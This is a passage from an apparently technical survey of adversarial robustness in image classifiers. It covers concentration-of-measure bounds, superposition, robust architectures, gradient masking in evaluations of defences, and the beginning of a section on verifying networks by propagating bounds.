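The minimum error rate α is necessary because the true function c is a classifier too. It is correct on every input, so its adversarial risk is zero at every ε. Without a minimum error rate, the intrinsic robustness of every dataset would be 100%. Mahloujifar and colleagues set α close to the error rates of the best classifiers, for example at 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10.

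A classifier's error region is the set of inputs it gets wrong. An attacker succeeds at x if some point of the error region lies within ε of x, so the adversarial risk is the probability that an input falls in the error region or within ε of it. Finding the intrinsic robustness means finding, among regions of probability at least α, the one that has the smallest probability after being enlarged by ε. The answer depends on how the inputs are distributed and how distance is measured, but not on the labels.

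### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional distributions, slightly enlarging any region with a noticeable probability makes it cover almost all of the distribution. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

The normal distribution is the simplest case. Suppose an input has d independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a single such feature is below t. If a region has probability a, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that enlarging it by a distance r gives a region with probability at least

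Φ( Φ⁻¹(a) + r ).

Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the probability of a region that starts at 1% rises to at least 50% when r = 2.33 and to at least 99% when r = 4.65. These distances do not depend on d, but two random inputs are about √(2d) apart. With 10,000 features, that is about 141, so a change of 4.65 is only about 3% of the usual distance between inputs.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gave a general argument for any concentrated distribution. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 1%, and enlarging any region of probability at least ½ by a distance b makes it cover more than 99% of inputs.

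1. Consider the inputs that are farther than b from every error. If they made up half of all inputs or more, enlarging this set by b would cover more than 99% of inputs, so it would have to include an error. That error would then be within b of an input that is supposed to be farther away, which is a contradiction. More than half of all inputs must therefore be within b of an error.
2. Enlarging this majority by another b covers more than 99% of inputs. Almost every input is therefore within 2b of an error.

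The argument applies to points spread evenly on a sphere or in a cube, among many other cases. If typical inputs have length 1, b shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows. The paper left open whether photographs are concentrated in this way.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500 ≈ 0.045.

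Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the unit sphere. The errors are farthest from other points, on average, if they form a single cap around a pole. A cap with 1% of the points starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of

2.33 / √500 ≈ 0.104.

In high dimensions, nearly all points on the sphere are close to the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.1 from an error, while two random points are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. On a three-dimensional globe, by contrast, a cap with 1% of the area reaches 11 degrees from the pole, and a point on the equator is 1.27 from the cap.

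Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the errors only slowly. With one error in a million, the cap starts at 4.75/√500 ≈ 0.21, which is double the distance for one error in a hundred. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

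Even so, a classifier that measures the length of the input and puts its boundary at 1.15 is robust on these data. It is always right, and no change smaller than 0.15 can cause an error. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier from the distances between points. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with squared units, which learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data. With a million training examples, the same network made no errors on random test points, but most of its 500 learned coefficients were outside the correct range, and it had adversarial examples. On the spheres, then, vulnerability follows from a small remaining error rate and disappears when that rate reaches zero.

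### Theorems that need no minimum error

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes results like this one, which depend on test errors, from limits that hold for every classifier. These universal limits need stronger assumptions about the data.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treated images as points in a cube with sides from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The share of its images that are misclassified, or have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

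1 − U × [ 1 − Φ(√(2π) × ε) ].

Suppose each of two classes is spread evenly over half of the cube, so U = 2. The formula gives at least 79% for ε = 0.5 and at least 98.8% for ε = 1. Both changes are tiny, since two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions are about 22.6 apart. The result applies even to the true function, because the two classes touch and a small change can give an input that truly belongs to the other class.

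The crucial assumption is that U is not enormous. If every colour value in a class fell in the lower half of its range, U would be 2 to the power 3,072. The formula would then give no useful bound until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so real classes probably occupy a far smaller part of the cube than this example class.

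The theorem is also weak for the ℓ∞ norm. In the example with two half-cubes, it guarantees failures on only 6% of a class at ε = 8/255. A better proof could not raise this figure much. If the true class depends only on whether one particular colour value exceeds 0.5, a classifier that checks this value fails only on the 6% of images where the value is within 8/255 of 0.5.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images. It turns d independent normal numbers into an image and has a Lipschitz constant of L. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share on which a change of length η can alter the classifier's answer is at least

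1 − √(π/2) × e^(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If L = 1 and the images have a typical length of √d, a change of that size is 20% of an image's length when d = 100, but only 2% when d = 10,000. The reason is again concentration, this time among the generator's random inputs.

The result applies to any way of sorting images into classes, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust to small changes, a smooth generator with a very large d cannot describe natural images. Smoothness is a strong assumption, because the output of such a generator must change gradually from cats to dogs, and the images in between count as part of the data. If there is a gap between the real classes, as Yang and colleagues argued, a generator with a small L cannot reproduce it.

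Restricting the attacker to images that the generator can produce makes little difference to how robust a classifier can be. Fawzi and colleagues showed that any classifier can be modified to replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce before classifying it. The modified classifier resists arbitrary changes at least half as large as the restricted changes that the original resisted.

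### Testing the assumptions on images

The number of pixels alone does not determine the limit on robustness. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with "big MNIST", which they made by replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b², but it multiplies both the length of the image and the smallest change that can defeat every classifier by b, so the limit stays the same relative to the size of the image. A version with 56 × 56 pixels has 3,136 dimensions, slightly more than CIFAR-10, yet the networks they trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool. They attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10's images, which makes its classes less tightly packed.

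Other evidence suggests that natural images vary in few dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of each CIFAR-10 class at about 10 by one method and 20 by another. If a classifier on a sphere in 20 dimensions has a 1% error rate, a typical point is about 0.5 from the nearest error, compared with 0.1 in 500 dimensions. Concentration would therefore be much weaker if images vary in so few dimensions.

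These estimates may be too low. The estimate of 10 comes from a method that weights each direction by how much the images vary along it, so fine details hardly affect it, even though an attacker can use them. The method behind the estimate of 20 underestimates the dimension unless there are very many images.

Salvatore and colleagues also measured the set of all inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class, most of which look like noise to a person. The set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. They argue that such a large set lies close to every image, and in a comparison of 18 networks they found that those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. This correlation does not establish causation, but if their explanation is right, fragility would come from the networks rather than from the image distribution.

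*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) fitted mixtures of normal distributions to handwritten zeros and sixes and varied the number of underlying dimensions. For one image, the smallest successful attack on the best possible classifier had a length of 22.6 with one underlying dimension, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred. The extra errors caused by attacks also fell towards zero as the number of underlying dimensions decreased. These results apply to the fitted distributions, which approximate the real digits.

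### How close trained networks come to the limits

Another way to test the argument is to look for an error region that grows slowly on real images. If a region contains 1% of the images and few others lie near it, a 1% error rate cannot by itself explain why a network is fragile. Gilmer and colleagues found such a region for MNIST by cutting off 1% of the digits along the direction in which they vary most. Other digits were on average 6.59 away from this region. For an ordinary network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3.

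Mahloujifar and colleagues, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, made the search more systematic. For ℓ∞ changes, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. For ℓ2 changes, they built the error region from balls. They then compared the results with adversarially trained networks from Mądry and colleagues and, for the ℓ2 norm, with a robust MNIST model by Schott and colleagues:

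| Dataset and limit | Error region found | After enlargement by ε | Trained model's error | Its error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

Concentration could explain most of the network's fragility on MNIST under the ℓ∞ limit, but much less of it in the other two cases. A smaller error region for CIFAR-10 grew from 5.94% to 18.13%, and networks have since come closer to that figure. A network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 has a similar clean error of 6.32% and fails on 26.29% of images under AutoAttack, about eight points more than the enlarged region.

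However, the search covered only simple shapes, so another region might grow less and give an adversarial risk below 18.13%. The search also does not show that anyone could train a classifier whose errors all fall in the chosen region.

Estimates based on generative models show a similar gap between the theoretical limit on robustness and what trained networks achieve. Fawzi and colleagues estimated that on CIFAR-10 an attacker can fool any classifier on at least a quarter of images with a change one tenth as long as the image. For an adversarially trained network, a change fifty times smaller was enough. On SVHN the bound was 36% of the image's length, while the best network they tested withstood changes of only 1.4%.

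Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoided the assumption of smooth transitions between classes by using a separate generator for each class. This requires a minimum error rate again. If a classifier is wrong on at least 5% of each class, its robust accuracy is at most about

1 − Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) + ε/L ).

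The limit is 74% when ε/L = 1 and 94% when ε/L = 0.1, so it depends heavily on how smooth the generators are. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used generators trained on MNIST and ImageNet and found a large gap between the calculated limits and the robustness of actual models.

### Adding label uncertainty

An error region that grows slowly may be one that no sensible classifier would have. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two normally distributed classes. The region that grows least is on the far side of one class, where inputs are easiest to classify. Real classifiers make most of their mistakes near the class boundary, where an attacker can reach many more inputs.

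They therefore required the error region to contain ambiguous images. Using the human labels in CIFAR-10H, they defined the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − the share of people who chose the official label + the share who chose the most popular other label.

If an image's official label is "cat", and 90% of people call it a cat and 10% call it a dog, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2. A value of 1 means another label is as popular as the official one, and a value of 2 means everyone agrees on a different label. The average was below 0.1 for all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that the leading robust networks misclassified.

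An estimate that ignored labels put the best possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 90%, for classifiers with at least 8% clean error and perturbations of up to 8/255. Requiring the error region to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17 lowered the estimate to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, so label uncertainty explained about a third of the gap between that network and the first estimate.

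Zhang and Evans present the 82% as an upper limit, but the search that produced it may have missed better regions. The limit also applies only to classifiers that make at least as many errors as the networks of 2021, on images at least as ambiguous. The large transformer of Wu and colleagues already has a clean error of 4.24%, so the limit does not apply to it.

If ambiguous images cause many of the errors, a classifier could decline to classify them. Zhang and Evans tested this with Carmon and colleagues' network. Leaving out the most ambiguous 2% of images raised its clean accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3% and its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. The robust gain was close to the maximum possible from leaving out 2% of images, but most of the network's failures under attack were on other images.

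### Which impossibility claims survive

The theorems are correct for the distributions they describe. On such data, a robust classifier would have to make almost no errors, and if the classes touch, no robust classifier could exist. Nobody has shown that photographs have such a distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the result for spheres as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robust image classification is impossible.

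Some of the images that an imperfect classifier labels correctly will lie close to errors, so its robust accuracy will usually be lower than its clean accuracy. But the estimate of 90% for CIFAR-10 implies that a classifier with 8% error need lose only about two more percentage points under attack at 8/255, whereas the network of Bartoldson and colleagues loses twenty. Concentration of measure therefore explains little of the fragility of current networks on these images.

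Allowing the error rate to fall to zero removes the limit on intrinsic robustness. Robust accuracy measured by benchmarks could still stay below 100%, because some attacks change what a picture really shows, but that can happen in any number of dimensions.

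## What an intrinsically robust architecture would need

High dimensions do not rule out a robust image classifier, so a suitable design might achieve robustness without adversarial training. Researchers have proposed that such a design might need to confine each class to a much smaller set of images, keep its internal features from interfering with one another, or sort images into the same categories as people do.

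### Narrower class regions

Salvatore and colleagues blame adversarial examples on the very large set of images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to each class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for a class c, and define it as

all images x with P(c | x) > 0.9.

To sample this set, they started from an image of random noise and changed its pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence in the class. They stopped when confidence passed 90%, then repeated the process from other noise images.

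They measured the dimension of the resulting sample in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the sample along its principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If a set of CIFAR-10-sized images varies equally in every direction, the ratio is 3,072. If the variance is 1 in ten directions and 0.0001 in all the others, the ratio is about 10.6. The other method compares each image's distance to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample. The second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first in two dimensions, but only 3.5% farther in twenty.

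The participation ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 10 for photographs of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network, compared with 20 for the photographs. The mismatch was larger on ImageNet, where a standard network's set had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

A simple model illustrates why this might matter. Suppose the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions, and an input is a random point in a cube with sides from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance from the input to the ellipsoid is about

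(D − d)/6 + [ the larger of 0 and √(d/6) − R ]²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which contributes 1/6 on average. The second is whatever gap remains in the ellipsoid's own directions. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is about 509, almost as much as the 512 between two random points. Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions.

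However, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, so the model alone does not produce adversarial examples of the usual size. The squared distance also depends on R, not just d. If R is close to zero, the two terms sum to D/6 whatever the value of d, so a set that is narrow in every direction is far from most inputs even if it has full dimension.

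### Whether dimension is the cause

In Salvatore and colleagues' comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust networks had sets that were lower-dimensional and farther from random noise. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250. In a few of their classes with the lowest dimensions (between 80 and 140), the samples were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. Nearly all other samples looked like noise.

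The correlation may partly result from how the researchers sampled the sets. Random noise has almost 3,072 dimensions. If a network is fragile, a tiny change to a noise image reaches 90% confidence, so the samples are still almost pure noise and keep nearly all of its dimensions. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the original noise. The measured dimension therefore depends on how far the search had to move, which is close to a measure of robustness. In an experiment on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters had equally high dimensions, which fits this explanation.

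The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to their correct answers on real photographs. Many real pictures of cats therefore fall outside a robust network's set for "cat".

One of the 18 networks is hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness requires low dimension. It has 43.21% robust accuracy, but its participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, nearly as high as an ordinary network's. A better test of causation would reduce the dimension directly, without adversarial examples, and check whether robustness improved.

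### Less interference between features

Another proposed cause is how networks store what they have learned. There is good evidence that a network represents many concepts as directions in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Networks seem to fit in more concepts by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which researchers call superposition.

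Overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap and is zero for directions at right angles. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the sum is small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for "dog" by 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, though nothing dog-like has entered the picture.

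Gorton and Lewis tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks learn to pack more features into the same space when features are rarely active. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features were active, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference in an ordinary network was twice that in a robust one.

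Evidence from full-sized networks is less direct because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which suggests less superposition. But robust networks may use fewer features simply because they don't respond to fragile patterns. That would explain both the better reconstruction and the robustness, even if interference had not caused the original fragility. In another experiment, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage of an image network as clean images did. One-step attacks barely changed the number, so an attack can succeed without activating many more features.

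Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could calculate the best attack. Each input lists several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the classes' representations overlap. The input changes that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any of the sizes they tested.

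The overlaps also explained why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the data had a strong pattern of correlations, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

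Reducing the overlap between classes did not prevent attacks on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted the attacks' effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the overlap was much smaller and the correlation fell to 0.16, but some attacks of only 2/255 still succeeded. Something other than interference in the final layer must explain most of the structure of these attacks, although earlier layers may have interference of their own.

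A network without superposition could still be vulnerable to attack. For example, it could store each weak feature in Tsipras and colleagues' data in a separate direction, and an attacker could still reverse all of these features by changing the input. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis point out that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, making a network of a given size more robust will unavoidably make it less capable, because superposition lets a network perform like a much larger one. Wider layers could compensate, but they would require more computation.

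### Categories that match people's

If a classifier agreed with people about every image, it would resist any change that does not affect human judgement. Some researchers have hoped that, conversely, training for robustness would produce more human-like vision. Earlier experiments with small images offer some support for this, since people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary one disagreed.

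*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, against one another in all six possible pairs. For each pair, the researchers searched the outputs of an image generator for images that one model confidently assigned to one class and the other model to a different class, such as a lion and a golden retriever. They used a generator so that the images would contain object-like shapes. Each pair of models yielded three images for each of 56 ordered pairs of classes, for a total of 1,008 images.

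Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each image. They mostly agreed, and the majority view of the other nine predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On images built to expose their failures, the models matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, no model did clearly better than chance.

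The average over the four models had to be about 50%, because the two models give opposite answers on each image, so exactly one of them matches any given person. One model could still have matched people much more often than its rivals, but none did. In a simulation, a model that shared people's categories scored about 86% to 88%.

Models that had no part in creating the images provide a fairer comparison. Across 17 other robust models, average agreement with an individual person was 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between two people. Agreement was no higher for models with higher robust accuracy.

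Adversarial training constrains a model's answers only close to real photographs, here within 4/255. Most of the generated images were farther away, so these models were not failing at the task they were trained for. Human-like categories would make a model robust to changes that people ignore, but a model can be fairly robust near photographs without them. A designer who wants human-like vision will therefore need to test for it separately.

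### Searching for a robust architecture

None of these proposals specifies which layers to build. Another approach is to try many architectures and keep those that resist attacks. Most such studies train the candidates adversarially. Some have found that making the last stage of a wide residual network narrower and shallower can help, as can replacing ReLU units with smoother ones. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) object in *NERO-Net* that such results do not show what the architecture contributes by itself. A smoother unit might help only because it gives the attack better gradients during training.

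Their own method searches by evolution and trains every candidate in the ordinary way. It starts from NSGA-Net, an architecture from an earlier evolutionary search, and makes random changes to the layers, their connections and the training settings. Each run evaluates 400 candidates and keeps the best according to

17 × C × A / (C + 16 × A),

where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under the one-step fast gradient sign method. The best candidate had C = 87.49% and A = 33.25%, a score of 0.798. The formula gives much more weight to clean accuracy. Raising A to 43.25% would add only about 0.03, while raising C by ten points would add about 0.08.

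The researchers chose the one-step attack because a stronger one would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving little basis for selecting among them. They then trained the winning architecture for longer and compared it with NSGA-Net. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that stayed correct at 8/255.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
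|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net, ordinary | 95.55% | 39.73% | 0.00% |
| NERO-Net, ordinary | 93.47% | 47.88% | 0.13% |
| NSGA-Net, adversarial | 84.89% | 64.93% | 50.75% |
| NERO-Net, adversarial | 84.08% | 60.09% | 44.69% |

The search selected for resistance to a weak attack and produced it, but almost all of that resistance disappeared under PGD. After adversarial training, NERO-Net was less robust than NSGA-Net, the architecture from which the search began. It classified about 34% of all test images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net. Valentim and colleagues suggest that NERO-Net, which has eight times as many parameters, needed a different training schedule. The adversarially trained NERO-Net did better against ℓ2 attacks, although the search had selected only for ℓ∞ robustness. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, it still classified 71%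 correctly under attack, compared with 61% for NSGA-Net.

Designers can also limit sensitivity directly by adding layers that do not magnify changes in their input, as 1-Lipschitz networks do throughout. Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, inserted one such block into models that rate image quality, where attackers try to inflate the rating. In one model, the block worked best late in the network, where it reduced the average inflation from 0.409 to 0.289 and hardly changed the model's agreement with human ratings. Near the start it made that agreement much worse, and in one position the inflation rose to 0.508. A layer that preserves distances cannot stop the layers around it from magnifying them. Adversarial training gave much stronger protection than the block in any position, but it lowered agreement with human ratings more than the late block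 did.

### Classifiers built from generative models

An ordinary classifier learns only to tell classes apart. A generative classifier instead learns what the images in each class look like, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(class | image) is proportional to P(image | class) × P(class).

A diffusion model can supply the first factor. The classifier adds noise to the image, has the model remove it once for each class, and favours the class for which the model does this most accurately. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) is an example of this approach.

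A generative classifier could in principle give each class a narrower region, because the probabilities of all images in a class must add up to 1, leaving little for noise. But Bayes' rule can undo this benefit, since it only compares classes. If a noise image has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ as a cat and 10⁻⁹⁰³ as a dog, and the two classes are equally common, the classifier gives a 99.9% probability that it is a cat. The classifier would therefore also have to reject images that are improbable under every class. There is some evidence that generative classifiers come closer to human judgement, since on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they predicted people's answers to controversial images better than ordinary classifiers did. Nobody had tested this on ImageNet-sized problems when the study of 1,008 images appeared.

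Running a diffusion model for every class also makes each prediction slow, so some researchers use the model only as a source of features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training at that stage. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) instead uses such features to improve adversarial training, and notes that the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training.

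### The multi-resolution ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described a classifier that appeared to match the best adversarially trained models without training on any adversarial examples. Its design was inspired by the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and sees an object at many levels of detail. The classifier receives four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

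The design also uses predictions from a network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer see a dog as a car, the intermediate layers often still indicate a dog. A plain average of the layers' scores would let one badly fooled layer outvote the others, so they combined the scores with a method they call CrossMax. Suppose three layers give these scores:

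| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 3, fooled | 0 | 10 |

The average score favours "dog" by 3.3 to 1.3. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−10, 0) for "cat" and "dog". It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are 0, and takes the median for each class. The result is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax picks the correct answer. The full design uses a high-ranking score for each class instead of the median.

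Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, using a large network pretrained on ImageNet. Attacks on the model also produced interpretable changes, such as visible features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a sign of robustness because adversarially trained networks often behave the same way.

### Gradient masking and the re-evaluation

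Results like these can be misleading if a design masks its gradients, so that attacks miss adversarial examples. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three ways this happens. Gradients can be missing or wrong, for example if a classifier rounds its score to the nearest 0.1, which hardly changes its decisions but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. They can vary at random between runs if the model itself uses randomness. They can also be too small or too large to use. Standard warning signs include the success of attacks that do not use gradients and a one-step attack that does better than attacks with many steps.

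Masking can be accidental or partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in a network whose components all had ordinary gradients, so a designer cannot rule it out by checking for obvious causes such as rounding.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the multi-resolution ensemble's random changes to the image and its use of CrossMax both mask its gradients. They first tested the original attack on a modified version of the model for which they knew every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claim of robustness.

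They then adapted the attack to the design. In outline, they searched for adversarial examples on a version of the model with a simple average in place of CrossMax, averaged the gradients over many random draws, and applied the results to the real model. These are the results on 100 test images, for models trained with the published code:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.9% | 64.1% |
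| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its limit on how much an image could be changed. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The researchers acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

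Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the ensemble under correctly limited attacks. Even 20% is less than half of the original 48%, and the best adversarially trained models reach about 44%. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what a picture shows. At a lecture, he showed two such images with a short list of possible classes, and the audience mostly agreed with the model's labels, which were "road" for a house and "mountain" for a view of the sea. This is a fair objection to counting every changed answer as a failure, but two images are too few to show how often this happens.

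The ensemble's interpretable gradients turned out to be poor evidence of robustness. Many robust models have them, but so can a fragile one.

### Why new designs need adapted attacks

AutoAttack uses fixed settings that were not chosen to suit a new design's components. This matters less for adversarially trained networks, which mostly use standard components and which researchers have spent years trying to break. When a new design gets its robustness from an unusual component, that component may be obstructing the attack. Selecting designs by their score under a fixed attack makes this problem worse, because obstructing the attack raises the score as much as robustness does.

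Past failures justify the suspicion. Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients, according to *TriShieldRAG* (2026). Florian Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more with attacks adapted to each. Most ensembles also remain vulnerable to adapted attacks, according to *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023).

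Attacks that don't use gradients are a useful check on whether a defence masks them. *REGroup* (2020), which combines several generative classifiers, withstood three such attacks, and its designers concluded that it did not mask gradients. However, these attacks are usually less efficient, so their failure is weaker evidence of robustness than the failure of an attack built for the design.

*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) replaces ordinary units with oscillators. Each is like an arrow of fixed length that turns over several time steps, pulled by the input and by neighbouring arrows. If a small change to the image disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours may pull them back. One such network, trained only on clean images, had 88.91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.91% under AutoAttack, and its designers called it "robust by design".

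In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* raised the second figure to 76.63% by first training the oscillators to predict one altered view of an image from another. It also reports 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Without this first stage, the same kind of network reached 64.98% on CIFAR-10. The oscillators are essential to the result, because an ordinary network with the first stage had almost no robustness.

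Both CIFAR figures would exceed those of the best adversarially trained models, but the tests differ. The oscillators start in random positions, so the researchers used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. For the multi-resolution ensemble, using more draws made the attack much stronger, up to about 100. The researchers also tried attacks without gradients, attacks transferred from another network and attacks of increasing strength, all sensible checks for masking.

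Robustness depended sharply on the number of dimensions in which the arrows turned. With four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy collapsed. The researchers interpret this as evidence that robustness requires particular dynamics. It could also mean that only the two-dimensional version obstructs the attack. An attack designed around the oscillators would help distinguish the two explanations.

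## Proving robustness by propagating bounds through a network

Attacks cannot prove that a network is robust, however well they are adapted to its design. A verifier is a program that tries to prove, for one image at a time, that no change within a limit ε alters the network's answer. Most work on verification concerns ℓ∞ changes, which let each input value x vary independently between x − ε and x + ε. The verifier tries to find how low the correct class's lead over each other class can fall within those ranges. If every lead stays above zero, no attack within those ranges can succeed, and the proof is a certificate for that image.

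### Complete and incomplete verification

Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves that the network is robust at the image or produces an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Both kinds should be sound, meaning they never certify a network as robust when it is not.

Complete verification is hard because of the ReLU units. A unit is off, and outputs zero, when its input is negative. Otherwise it is on. If the attacker could not switch any unit on or off, the network would behave like the linear classifier in the earlier example, and the worst change would be easy to calculate. If the attacker can switch n units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off to consider. A network with 300 units, tiny by modern standards, can have about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

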